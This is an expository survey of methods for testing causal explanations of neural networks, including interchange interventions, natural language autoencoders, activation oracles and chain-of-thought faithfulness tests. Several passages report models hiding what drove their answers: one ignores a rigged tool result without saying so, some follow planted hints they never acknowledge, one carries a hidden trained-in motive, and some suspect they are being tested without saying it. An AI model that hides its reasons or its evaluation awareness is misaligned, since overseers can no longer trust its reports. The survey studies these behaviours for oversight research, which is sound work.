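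Splitting the inputs into groups can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Li and colleagues looked for the state in which the model Llama-3.1-8B holds the language spoken in a city. Their candidate scored only 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent within each of two groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the state between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a state with no role in the answer would also pass. The high scores within these groups are therefore weak evidence that the state carries the language. Li and colleagues conclude that it doesn't represent language in general.

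### How many swaps are enough

Since nobody can test every pair of inputs, an accuracy score is an estimate from a sample. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, and each test gives a score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|estimate − true average| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The true average covers all the inputs and swaps the claim is about. With 1,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 0.043, so a method that scores 0.93 isn't clearly better than one that scores 0.90.

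The formula doesn't apply if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good, as often happens. Asiaee offers margins that stay valid however often the researcher checks. There is a simple version and a more complex one that narrows faster when the scores vary little. Researchers may also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, if they weight the results to correct for choosing those swaps more often.

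One experiment used simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The best version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10 percent chance of being part of a swap, the simplified network agreed with the original 99 percent of the time. Establishing an accuracy of at least 90 percent took 1,141 tests with the simple margins and only 64 with the more complex ones. But agreement between the same two networks fell to 69 percent when each unit had a 50 percent chance, so an accuracy score means little unless the researcher also reports which swaps it covers.

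Asiaee also patched sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. Every set recovered 96 or 97 percent of the model's preference for the right name. More tests would make these figures more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the smallest set is the whole mechanism or just a part of it that can restore the behaviour. Asiaee accepts this limit, since the margins apply to the size of a measured effect and don't establish that an explanation has found the right causal structure.

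### Attributions compared with measured effects

Changing internal units one at a time is slow, so researchers may instead rely on a feature attribution method to rank them. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such rankings with the effects of interventions. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 units for one layer of GPT-2 small, trained classifiers on these units to predict whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. They then changed 116 of the units in the language model, one by one, and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

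The SHAP ranking matched the size of these effects only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP also did not reliably indicate whether a unit pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear classifier's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. For the small neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between explanation methods was therefore weak evidence that they had identified causes in this experiment.

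The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because the SHAP values explained the classifiers while the interventions tested GPT-2. A classifier can rely on information that GPT-2 never uses to choose its next word, and SHAP could describe that classifier correctly. But someone who used the SHAP ranking to choose which units to edit in GPT-2 would still often choose badly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences to know where the change in sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, a unit whose activity had changed outranked an unchanged one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the figure was 52 percent, hardly better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many units, so no single unit stands out. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, and many of its correlations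 were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Training with swaps

Developers can also train a network to have a particular causal structure, instead of looking for one in a finished network. In interchange intervention training, they swap internal states between inputs and train the network to produce the output that the causal model gives for the same swap. The adding network would learn to output 9 for [1, 3, 5], but 14 for the same input when L3 is given its value from [4, 5, 6]. The developers then know that L3 holds the partial sum because they trained the network to put it there.

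*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of training to produce explanations in sentences. The method leaves unchanged an already trained classifier that takes an image with some text, for example to judge whether a meme is offensive. GPT-2 small receives the classifier's hidden state and writes an explanation. Another component condenses GPT-2's word scores into a list of numbers, and a copy of the classifier's final part predicts the label from that list.

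During training, the same swaps take place in the original final part and in its copy, each time on a random 20 percent of the neurons. If the two give different probabilities p and q afterwards, the penalty is

Σ p · log(p/q)

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give an example with three possible labels. After a swap, the original outputs 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, and the copy outputs 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The penalty for this difference is about 0.036 (using base-10 logarithms), and it would be 0 if the outputs matched. Other penalties train the copy to give the same labels as the original and have similar weights, and train GPT-2 to imitate reference explanations written by people or another language model.

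Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested the result by altering the classifier's hidden state until its label changed and checking whether the explainer's label changed in the same way. Their score combined this check with the proportion of cases in which the explainer still produced usable text. CAuSE did best in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, with scores from 25 to 81 out of 100. The versions it beat lacked both the swaps and the penalty for different weights, so it is unclear how much the swaps contributed.

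A high score means that the explainer's label follows the classifier's, but the explainer's stated reason could still be wrong. When asked whether a picture showed a storm, one classifier answered yes, and CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may have used a shortcut. Testing this would require giving the classifier a colour version of the same picture.

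The training doesn't guarantee such reasons either. The copy predicts the label from GPT-2's scores for the whole vocabulary, which contain far more information than the words in the sentence. The user sees only the sentence, but the formal result that CAuSE is a causal abstraction of the classifier covers the entire arrangement. A version without the extra training often produced sentences closer to the reference explanations. That isn't evidence against the faithfulness of CAuSE's sentences, because the people who wrote the references may have given reasons that the classifier didn't use.

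### Edits that mislead and effects that stay hidden

Changing internal states can put a network into a condition that no real input produces. Suppose a network outputs c + 10(a − b), where a and b are internal states that are equal on every real input. The second term is then 0 on every real input, so a makes no difference to the output. But if we copy a from an input where both states are 2 into a run where both are 1, the output rises by 10. An experimenter could easily mistake a for a cause of the network's ordinary behaviour.

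Interchange interventions reduce this risk because each swapped value is one that the network had on some real input. Some risk remains, since that value may never have occurred together with the other values in the run. Experiments can't avoid new combinations entirely, because sometimes only a new combination can separate two possible causes, as with the lender's steady jobs and high incomes.

Backup pathways cause the opposite error by hiding the effect of a real cause. In the toy lender whose score is the larger of income and savings, removing income barely lowers the score if savings are nearly as large. Someone who removed only income would conclude that it hardly matters. Removing both shows that the score depends on them.

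Munigety found something similar in GPT-2 small. Some sparse autoencoder units responded strongly to particular names, and removing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. Yet with fifteen such units removed at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98 percent of prompts. Backup pathways may explain this, but the fifteen units accounted for only 31 percent of the variance in the layer's activations, so much of the information about names could be elsewhere in the same layer.

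The units that responded most selectively to a name tended to have smaller effects on the output (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety changed the prompts, the units still responded to their names but affected the answer less. The attention heads' effects were more stable, and restoring the most important head still gave a recovery of 0.96 on reworded prompts. An explanation that has passed a causal test can therefore become less accurate when the prompts change, and checking that its units still respond to the right words wouldn't detect this.

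The time and computation needed to produce an explanation vary a lot. Munigety identified the important heads in GPT-2 small in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, but for a narrow task that other researchers had already worked out. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed several hours to understand Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. CAuSE needs little computation to produce its sentences once its explainer is trained, but every combination of classifier and dataset needs a new explainer, with about 450 million weights to train. None of these methods yet looks practical for a bank that must explain its decision to every refused applicant. They seem better suited to an audit of a few important questions about a model.

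### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues set out which conclusions each kind of experiment supports. The table applies their scheme to the main kinds of evidence about a network's internal states.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a concept from a layer | The layer contains information about the concept | The model uses that information |
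| A label predicts when a sparse autoencoder unit is active | The label distinguishes texts that activate the unit from others | The unit affects the output in the way the label suggests |
| Patching a set of components changes the output | Changing these components is enough to shift the output on the tested prompts | The components are necessary, or are the only mechanism |
| Adding a direction to the activations makes the model more polite | The direction offers some control over politeness | The model itself uses this direction to represent politeness |

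Patching tests whether restoring a component is enough to recover a model's output, while removal tests whether the component is necessary. In the toy lender with income and savings, restoring either number after setting both to 0 brings back nearly the whole score, although neither is necessary by itself. Joshi and colleagues endorse an earlier recommendation to use both methods. They add that patching cannot show that a mechanism is unique unless researchers also rule out the alternatives.

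Their pilot study applied the same scheme to the wording of 50 papers, which covered the main methods in the field but weren't a formal random sample. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted 186 claims and graded each one twice on Pearl's levels, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording implied. People defined the levels and oversaw the process. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84 percent needed no correction.

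Of the 185 claims whose methods were graded, 99 (53.5 percent) were worded more strongly than their methods supported. One other claim received no grade for its method. The wording was one level too high in 76 of the 99, typically when a paper had patched some components and called them "the circuit". It was two levels too high in the other 23, for example when a paper had only trained a probe but wrote that the model "encodes" something. Twelve of the 99 were included only because of conventional phrases like these, and counting those 12 as acceptable lowers the share to 47.0 percent.

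The range from 47 to 54 percent seems less robust than Joshi and colleagues think. When they ran the same language model again with a single fixed prompt, it labeled the wording as exaggerated in only 41.9 percent of the claims. Seven language models, including this one, graded the wording. Their agreement was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.

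Their grading instructions and their checklist for other researchers also assign the levels differently. In the grading instructions, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim and interchange interventions are evidence at the level of intervention. In the checklist, "encodes" is a claim about association and interchange interventions are counterfactual evidence. Suppose a paper concluded from an interchange intervention that L3 in the adding network "encodes" the sum of the first two numbers. This would be an exaggeration under the grading instructions but acceptable under the checklist. A safer sentence would report only that giving L3 its value from [4, 5, 6] changed the output for [1, 3, 5] from 9 to 14.

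## Turning internal states into sentences

An interchange intervention tests an existing hypothesis. To find new ones, researchers have tried using language models to describe a network's internal states in words. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of single neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied the procedure to the units of sparse autoencoders. A language model receives the texts that most activate a unit and proposes a label for what they have in common, such as "city names".

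Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, describe one way to score such labels. A second model, called a simulator, receives a label E and a text x and estimates how active the unit will be on each word. The best label is the one for which these estimates, â(x, E), correlate most closely with the measured activity a(x):

best label = argmax_E average over x of corr( a(x), â(x, E) )

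Suppose a unit is active on loan applications that mention a high income. In the lender's old records, those applications also mention a steady job, so the label "steady job" can score as well as "high income". More varied texts would help separate the two labels, but even "high income" would only describe what activates the unit. The unit might make approval more likely, make the model ask for proof of income, or have no effect on the output, and the label would get the same score in all three cases.

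### From an activation to a text and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that describes a whole activation in several sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the language model they want to study:

- The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z. The activation takes the place of one word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
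- The reconstructor turns z back into an activation, AR(z). It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from, with a learned map that converts its last activation into an estimate of h.

Nobody knows the right description of an activation, so there is no answer key to train on. Training instead minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one:

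L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the reconstruction of (0.6, 0.8) was (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If errors of this size were typical, and guessing the average gave an error of 0.4, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

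An unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with summaries. They gave short texts to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. With this training, the verbalizer first learned to write what a well-informed reader of the text would guess. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage.

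The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring attempts more likely. A description scored well if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from it, and the reconstructor kept learning from the same descriptions. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require readable text. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries the text became garbled even as the FVE rose, which was another reason to start from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a separate penalty also helps keep the text readable. Šekrst and Geld explain that it grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after training on the summaries. Training therefore rewards text that roughly matches the style of the summaries and lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation, but it doesn't directly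 reward true statements about what the activation does.

The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Each activation's description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

### Editing the text to change the output

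To find out whether the descriptions have a causal connection to the model's output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, so the model may have prepared the rhyme before it began the line. They tested this in three steps:

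1. Edit the description so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
2. Reconstruct an activation from each version and subtract: Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).
3. Add this difference to the model's real activation at the line break, with a chosen strength α: h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked in about half the attempts, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

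Adding a vector for "mouse" might promote that word whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt, which contains instructions that come before the user's message, included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single point in the prompt. Odd answers became much more likely, and a random vector had less effect. The edit changed only the stated consequence of giving an even number, so it can't have worked simply by promoting a word it contained.

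This setup is fragile. The share of even answers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the publicly available version of the model.

Like the swap from Texas to California, these experiments compare a prediction with the original model's output. But they test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer, because they show that the reconstructor can turn "penalty" into a change that affects the model roughly as a penalty would. The verbalizer could still be wrong about the original activation, since a push towards "mouse" might succeed even if the model had no plan to write "rabbit".

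A more demanding test replaced the activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited text. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhymes, perhaps because the plan matters at a different layer or extends over several words. In Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when applied at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

The descriptions have also suggested hypotheses that other methods then confirmed. In one safety audit, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool replied, and an attribution graph supported this. Units for "ends in 91" were already active during the question and outweighed a unit for "ends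 in 92". Early versions of the model also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Haiku 3.5. The auditor had no access to the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it could use descriptions of the model's internal states, and in less than 3 percent when it had only other tools. The descriptions evidently help find leads, although most attempts still failed.

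### Confabulated details

Descriptions also contain confabulations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the process being explained. One description of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the verbalizer's claims against the original texts. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer cited a chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes.

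False claims remained common throughout reinforcement learning, at a roughly constant rate. It is somewhat surprising that training did not replace them with true ones, because deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The descriptions became more informative in other ways, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent.

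The confabulations don't appear to be a private code. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French, the FVE fell only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they cut the descriptions to two or three sentences, but shortening them also removes ordinary information.

All these checks test claims about the input text, which anyone can read. They don't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong about what the model does with that text.

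### Identifying a state and describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction proves only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose we describe an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the reconstruction score stays the same when we delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

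The network that adds three numbers gives a simple case. For the input [1, 3, 5], its state L3 holds 4, the sum of the first two numbers. Compare two descriptions:

- L3 holds 4, and the network will add the third number to it.
- L3 holds 4, and the network will subtract it from the third number.

Both contain the number 4, so a reconstructor could rebuild the state perfectly from either. But if we set L3 to 9, the correct description predicts an output of 9 + 5 = 14, and the false one predicts 5 − 9 = −4. Only the experiment distinguishes them. (Šekrst and Geld see a similar gap in the reasoning that language models write out before their answers, where training rewards the answer.)

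The "reward" edit seems to count against this objection, since replacing a word about the state's role changed both the reconstruction and the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word simply points to a different region in activation space. A false word that pointed to the same region would score just as well, and the evidence came from the model's answers, not the score.

That seems right about the score, but the edit does test part of what the words mean. Suppose the verbalizer and the reconstructor had both learned "reward" and "penalty" with their meanings swapped. They could still reconstruct activations perfectly, but changing "reward" to "penalty" should then have reinforced the even answers. The result makes such a swap unlikely for these two words.

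The result doesn't establish what kind of state the descriptions capture. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the description captures the model's latent belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to produce certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way. Adding the vector may have much the same effect as telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized.

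Šekrst and Geld propose routinely editing claims about a state's role to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and users should treat the claim as unverified. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also list claims about a state's role separately from claims that only identify the state. They would use the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

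Some of the most important claims are uncheckable in this way. Anthropic uses verbalizers to look for signs that a model suspects it is taking a test but doesn't say so. It reports such signs on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The signs tended to become rarer when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that only responds to how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results, so the results don't establish that the model believes it is taking a test.

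The descriptions can also miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's written output than in the descriptions, partly because the researchers sampled only fifty words or word parts from each long response. But even descriptions sampled next to an explicit mention of the suspicion didn't express it. A description with no sign of suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

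### Starting from false summaries

If the score doesn't depend on truth, a verbalizer that starts out making false statements might keep making them while learning to reconstruct activations well. In 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one verbalizer from ordinary summaries and another from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false but related to the text. A language model then judged how many of each verbalizer's claims were plausible. In this experiment, "plausible" means true of the text, though elsewhere it means convincing to a reader.

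| | Started from ordinary summaries | Started from false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the gap in reconstruction, but more than 99 percent of the second verbalizer's claims were still implausible. The first verbalizer's claims became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

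Training removed text that didn't help the reconstructor. In a related test, the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped it within the first 12 percent of reinforcement learning, probably because descriptions have a maximum length and an unchanging sentence carries no information about the activation. A false statement that varies with the text can remain, because the reconstructor can learn which activations it goes with.

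A few true details may also account for much of the FVE. Even the false summaries nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. A verbalizer trained only on the summaries' last paragraph, which describes the final word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The experiment used a small model and little training data, so its percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. Its claims were true of the text 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. Yet its FVE was only about 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen verbalizer whose claims were almost all false. FVE isn't strictly comparable across models, but a high FVE can't replace checking the claims.

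### One wrong word

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well reconstruction separates a true description from a false one that closely resembles it. The experiment used a published verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from real conversations. Each candidate description c of an activation h got the score

cos(AR(c), h)

which is 1 if the reconstructed activation points in exactly the same direction as the original.

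When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the right description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in the right description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". Against these altered versions, the original won only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 73 percent, so the result is compatible with guessing.

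Changes in the angle between the reconstruction and the original activation help explain this. Substituting the description of another conversation increased the angle by about 24 degrees on average. A light rewording that kept the meaning increased it by 1.8 degrees, but a single false claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees. The score therefore penalised rewording a true description far more than introducing a false claim with little change to the wording.

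A private code is unlikely to be the reason. In a separate test, rewriting a description without changing its meaning typically moved the reconstruction by only 2.1 percent of the distance to another conversation's description. This agrees with Anthropic's paraphrase tests. (Shuffling the individual words moved it by 15 percent, so word order does matter.)

Denamganaï's result extends Šekrst and Geld's objection. They accept that reconstruction can support the claims that identify a state, but Denamganaï found that an error in one of those claims hardly affected the score.

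However, Denamganaï has to assume that the verbalizer's original description is true. If this verbalizer confabulates as often as the one trained from ordinary summaries on the same model, many of the comparisons would be between two false claims, and a result near chance would be unsurprising. The altered claims also concerned only the content of the conversation, and reconstruction might do better or worse at separating true from false claims about what the model plans or intends.

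### Rewarding correct answers and recovered text

Other verbalizers learn from examples where researchers can check the text. What Karvonen and colleagues call an activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in. Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answer, for instance because an instruction in the prompt determined the topic of the conversation, and reward it for giving that answer.

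This connects the oracle's statements to facts, but only to facts that researchers can establish by other means. The wording of a question can also help an oracle guess a plausible answer without using the activation much, as when the question is whether a model represents the user as Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10 percent. One oracle invented an explanation about making a name memorable when it was asked about a request to bypass electronic locks.

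Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, point out that when a model answers questions about an activation, a wrong answer is hard to diagnose, because the model may have failed to read the information from the activation or lost it while answering. Their method, AVPO, separates these steps. An inverter tries to rewrite the original text from its final activation, without seeing any question. Another model then answers questions using only the rewritten text, so a person can inspect what the answers are based on.

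The inverter produces eight versions of each text, and training favours those with a higher reward:

R = λ_g · G + λ_d · D + λ_a · A

G measures whether the rewritten text supports correct answers about the gist of the original, and D does the same for details. A measures the overlap in names and numbers, and the three weights λ add up to 1. Suppose the original contains four names and numbers in total, and the rewritten text contains three, of which two are correct. Then 2/3 of those in the rewritten text are correct, and 2/4 of those in the original are recovered. A combines the two shares as 2 · (2/3 · 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) ≈ 0.57, so it falls when the inverter adds a wrong name or number and when it leaves one out.

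On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of AVPO scored 0.63 for gist and 0.62 for details. An activation oracle scored 0.38 and 0.47, and the strongest earlier method scored 0.45 and 0.53. The comparison may favour AVPO, because the same language model judged the answers during training and in the final test. Training also made the text repetitive. In 37 percent of outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 1.5 percent before training with the reward began.

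Zhao and colleagues call their method faithful, but they test this by comparing its output with the text the model had processed. A perfect inverter would print that text, which an auditor usually already has. Recovering the text would show that the information was still available in the activation, but not which parts of that information affected the model's output.

### Rewarding correct predictions of experiments

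Li and colleagues instead train a model, called the explainer, to predict the measured results of interventions. In one task, the model under study completes "Paris is the capital of" while researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the completion will change and, if so, to what. In another task, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer has to predict how the model under study would answer without it.

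The researchers run each experiment and use its result as the correct answer. Write M for the model under study, q for a question about an intervention and T(M, q) for the measured result. Training minimises

−E[ log p( T(M, q) | q ) ]

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to a statement of that result. The loss is small only if the explainer considers the true outcome likely.

The table shows how often different explainers predicted the whole result correctly for Qwen3-8B, an open model.

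| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model did badly partly because it predicted a change of answer in only 8.6 percent of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that the answer changed in about half of them. Evidently, a model that produces such effects can't necessarily report them reliably.

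Li and colleagues found that a trained copy of a model explained that model better than a different model did, which they describe as a model's privileged access to its own internals. Much of the advantage may come from the copy's activations being similar to the original's. At labeling internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse than a trained copy of the smaller model. It improved after the researchers taught it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format.

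This is the only method here that teaches causal content directly. "The completion would change to Italy" is a what-if claim, and training rewards it only if the experiment confirms it. In the labelling task, the same training procedure rewards labels that merely correlate with a unit's activity, so whether it teaches causal content depends on the source of the correct answers.

The predictions cover only the kinds of intervention in the training data. For replaced activations, the training data covered only simple factual sentences, with about a quarter of the layers changed at a time. The predictions on that task are wrong more than a third of the time, and anyone with access to the model can run the experiment instead. Li and colleagues recommend checking the explanations against such experiments whenever the stakes are high. A fast explainer could still help researchers choose which experiments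 to run.

Even correct predictions can mislead if the training experiments are too simple. An explainer trained only on experiments that remove one feature at a time would miss backup pathways, such as those in the toy lender whose score is the larger of income and savings.

The example of the lender that approves applicants on income alone shows how a false explanation would score under the different rewards. Suppose the lender uses a language model that reads application letters, and every letter in the old records mentions both a steady job and a high income, or neither. A verbalizer describes an approval as "the model relies on the applicant's steady job".

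| Method | What training rewards | Would training on the old letters correct the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | Estimates that match a unit's measured activity | No, because the job and the income occur in the same letters |
| Natural language autoencoder | Text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation | Not if "steady job" identifies the activation as well as "high income" does |
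| Activation oracle | The known answer to a question | Only if researchers already know what the model relies on |
| AVPO | Recovery of the gist, details, names and numbers of the letter | No, because the letter does mention a steady job |
| Training on measured interventions | Correct predictions of what an intervention does | Yes, if researchers remove the job and the income separately |

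## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Verbalizers need access to a model's activations. Most people who ask why a language model gave an answer have only the text it wrote, which often includes an explanation. That explanation could have affected the answer only if the model wrote it before the answer.

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps then become part of the text from which the model computes its answer. Write x for the question, r for the reasoning and y for the answer. The causal graph has three arrows:

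x → r, r → y, x → y

The arrow from x to y is there because the model can still read the question while it writes the answer. A detail in the question can therefore affect the answer through the reasoning, directly, or both.

If the model answers first and then writes an explanation e, the graph is different:

x → y, x → e, y → e

When a model writes its explanation e after its answer y, the explanation can't have helped produce the answer, so the causal graph has no arrow from e to y. The explanation can still correctly report how the answer was produced, as a feature attribution can.

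*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the text reflect how the model reached its answer, and text written before or after the answer can meet it. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning, so only reasoning written before the answer can meet it. Suppose a lender's language model writes "the income is high, so approve". If this is explanatorily faithful, lowering the income on the form should change the decision. If it is also causally faithful, changing the written sentence to "the income is low" should affect the decision too, and no important factor, such as the applicant's postcode, should influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

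### Planting a hint

Nobody knows all the causes of a typical answer, so researchers plant one. Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023, when they showed that models interpret evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seem predetermined. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)".
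3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted one. In these, the hint made the difference.
4. Check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint's influence.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives an example from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model has to judge whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt ends with the user's opinion that the answer is no. The model answers no, reasoning that the act is minor and perhaps a little rude. Without the opinion, it answers yes.

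Hase and Potts write that this reasoning contains nothing about the user's opinion, but the text they print includes a remark that the user thinks the answer is no. The remark isn't connected to the model's choice, so whether it counts as an acknowledgement may depend on how strict the grader is.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8 percent. It suggests three reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, its grader used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model's provider may have updated the model in between. Both rates therefore depend on the hints and the grader as well as the model. Even at the higher rate, the model's reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in about one in four influenced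 answers.

A model could also pass by blaming the hint every time. Hase and Potts therefore have a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and predict what the answer would have been without the hint. They score the result as

√( recall · (1 − false positive rate) )

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it flags. If the reasoning always included a statement that the hint caused the answer, the monitor would flag every answer, so recall and the false positive rate would both be 1 and the score would be 0.

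Hint tests may become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that planted hints sway newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores such hints could still leave other causes out of its explanations.

### Changing the reasoning

A hint test treats the model's reasoning as a report. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on that reasoning by editing or deleting it and checking whether the answer changes. This approach goes back to work such as Lanham and colleagues' in 2023.

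Suppose a model is adding 17, 25 and 8, and begins with "17 + 25 = 42". A researcher changes 42 to 43 and lets the model continue. If it answers 51, it used the written sum. If it answers 50, it either recalculated from the question or corrected the error. The researcher can also delete the steps and ask the model to answer without them. A correct answer would show that the steps weren't necessary, but the model may still have used them when it had them.

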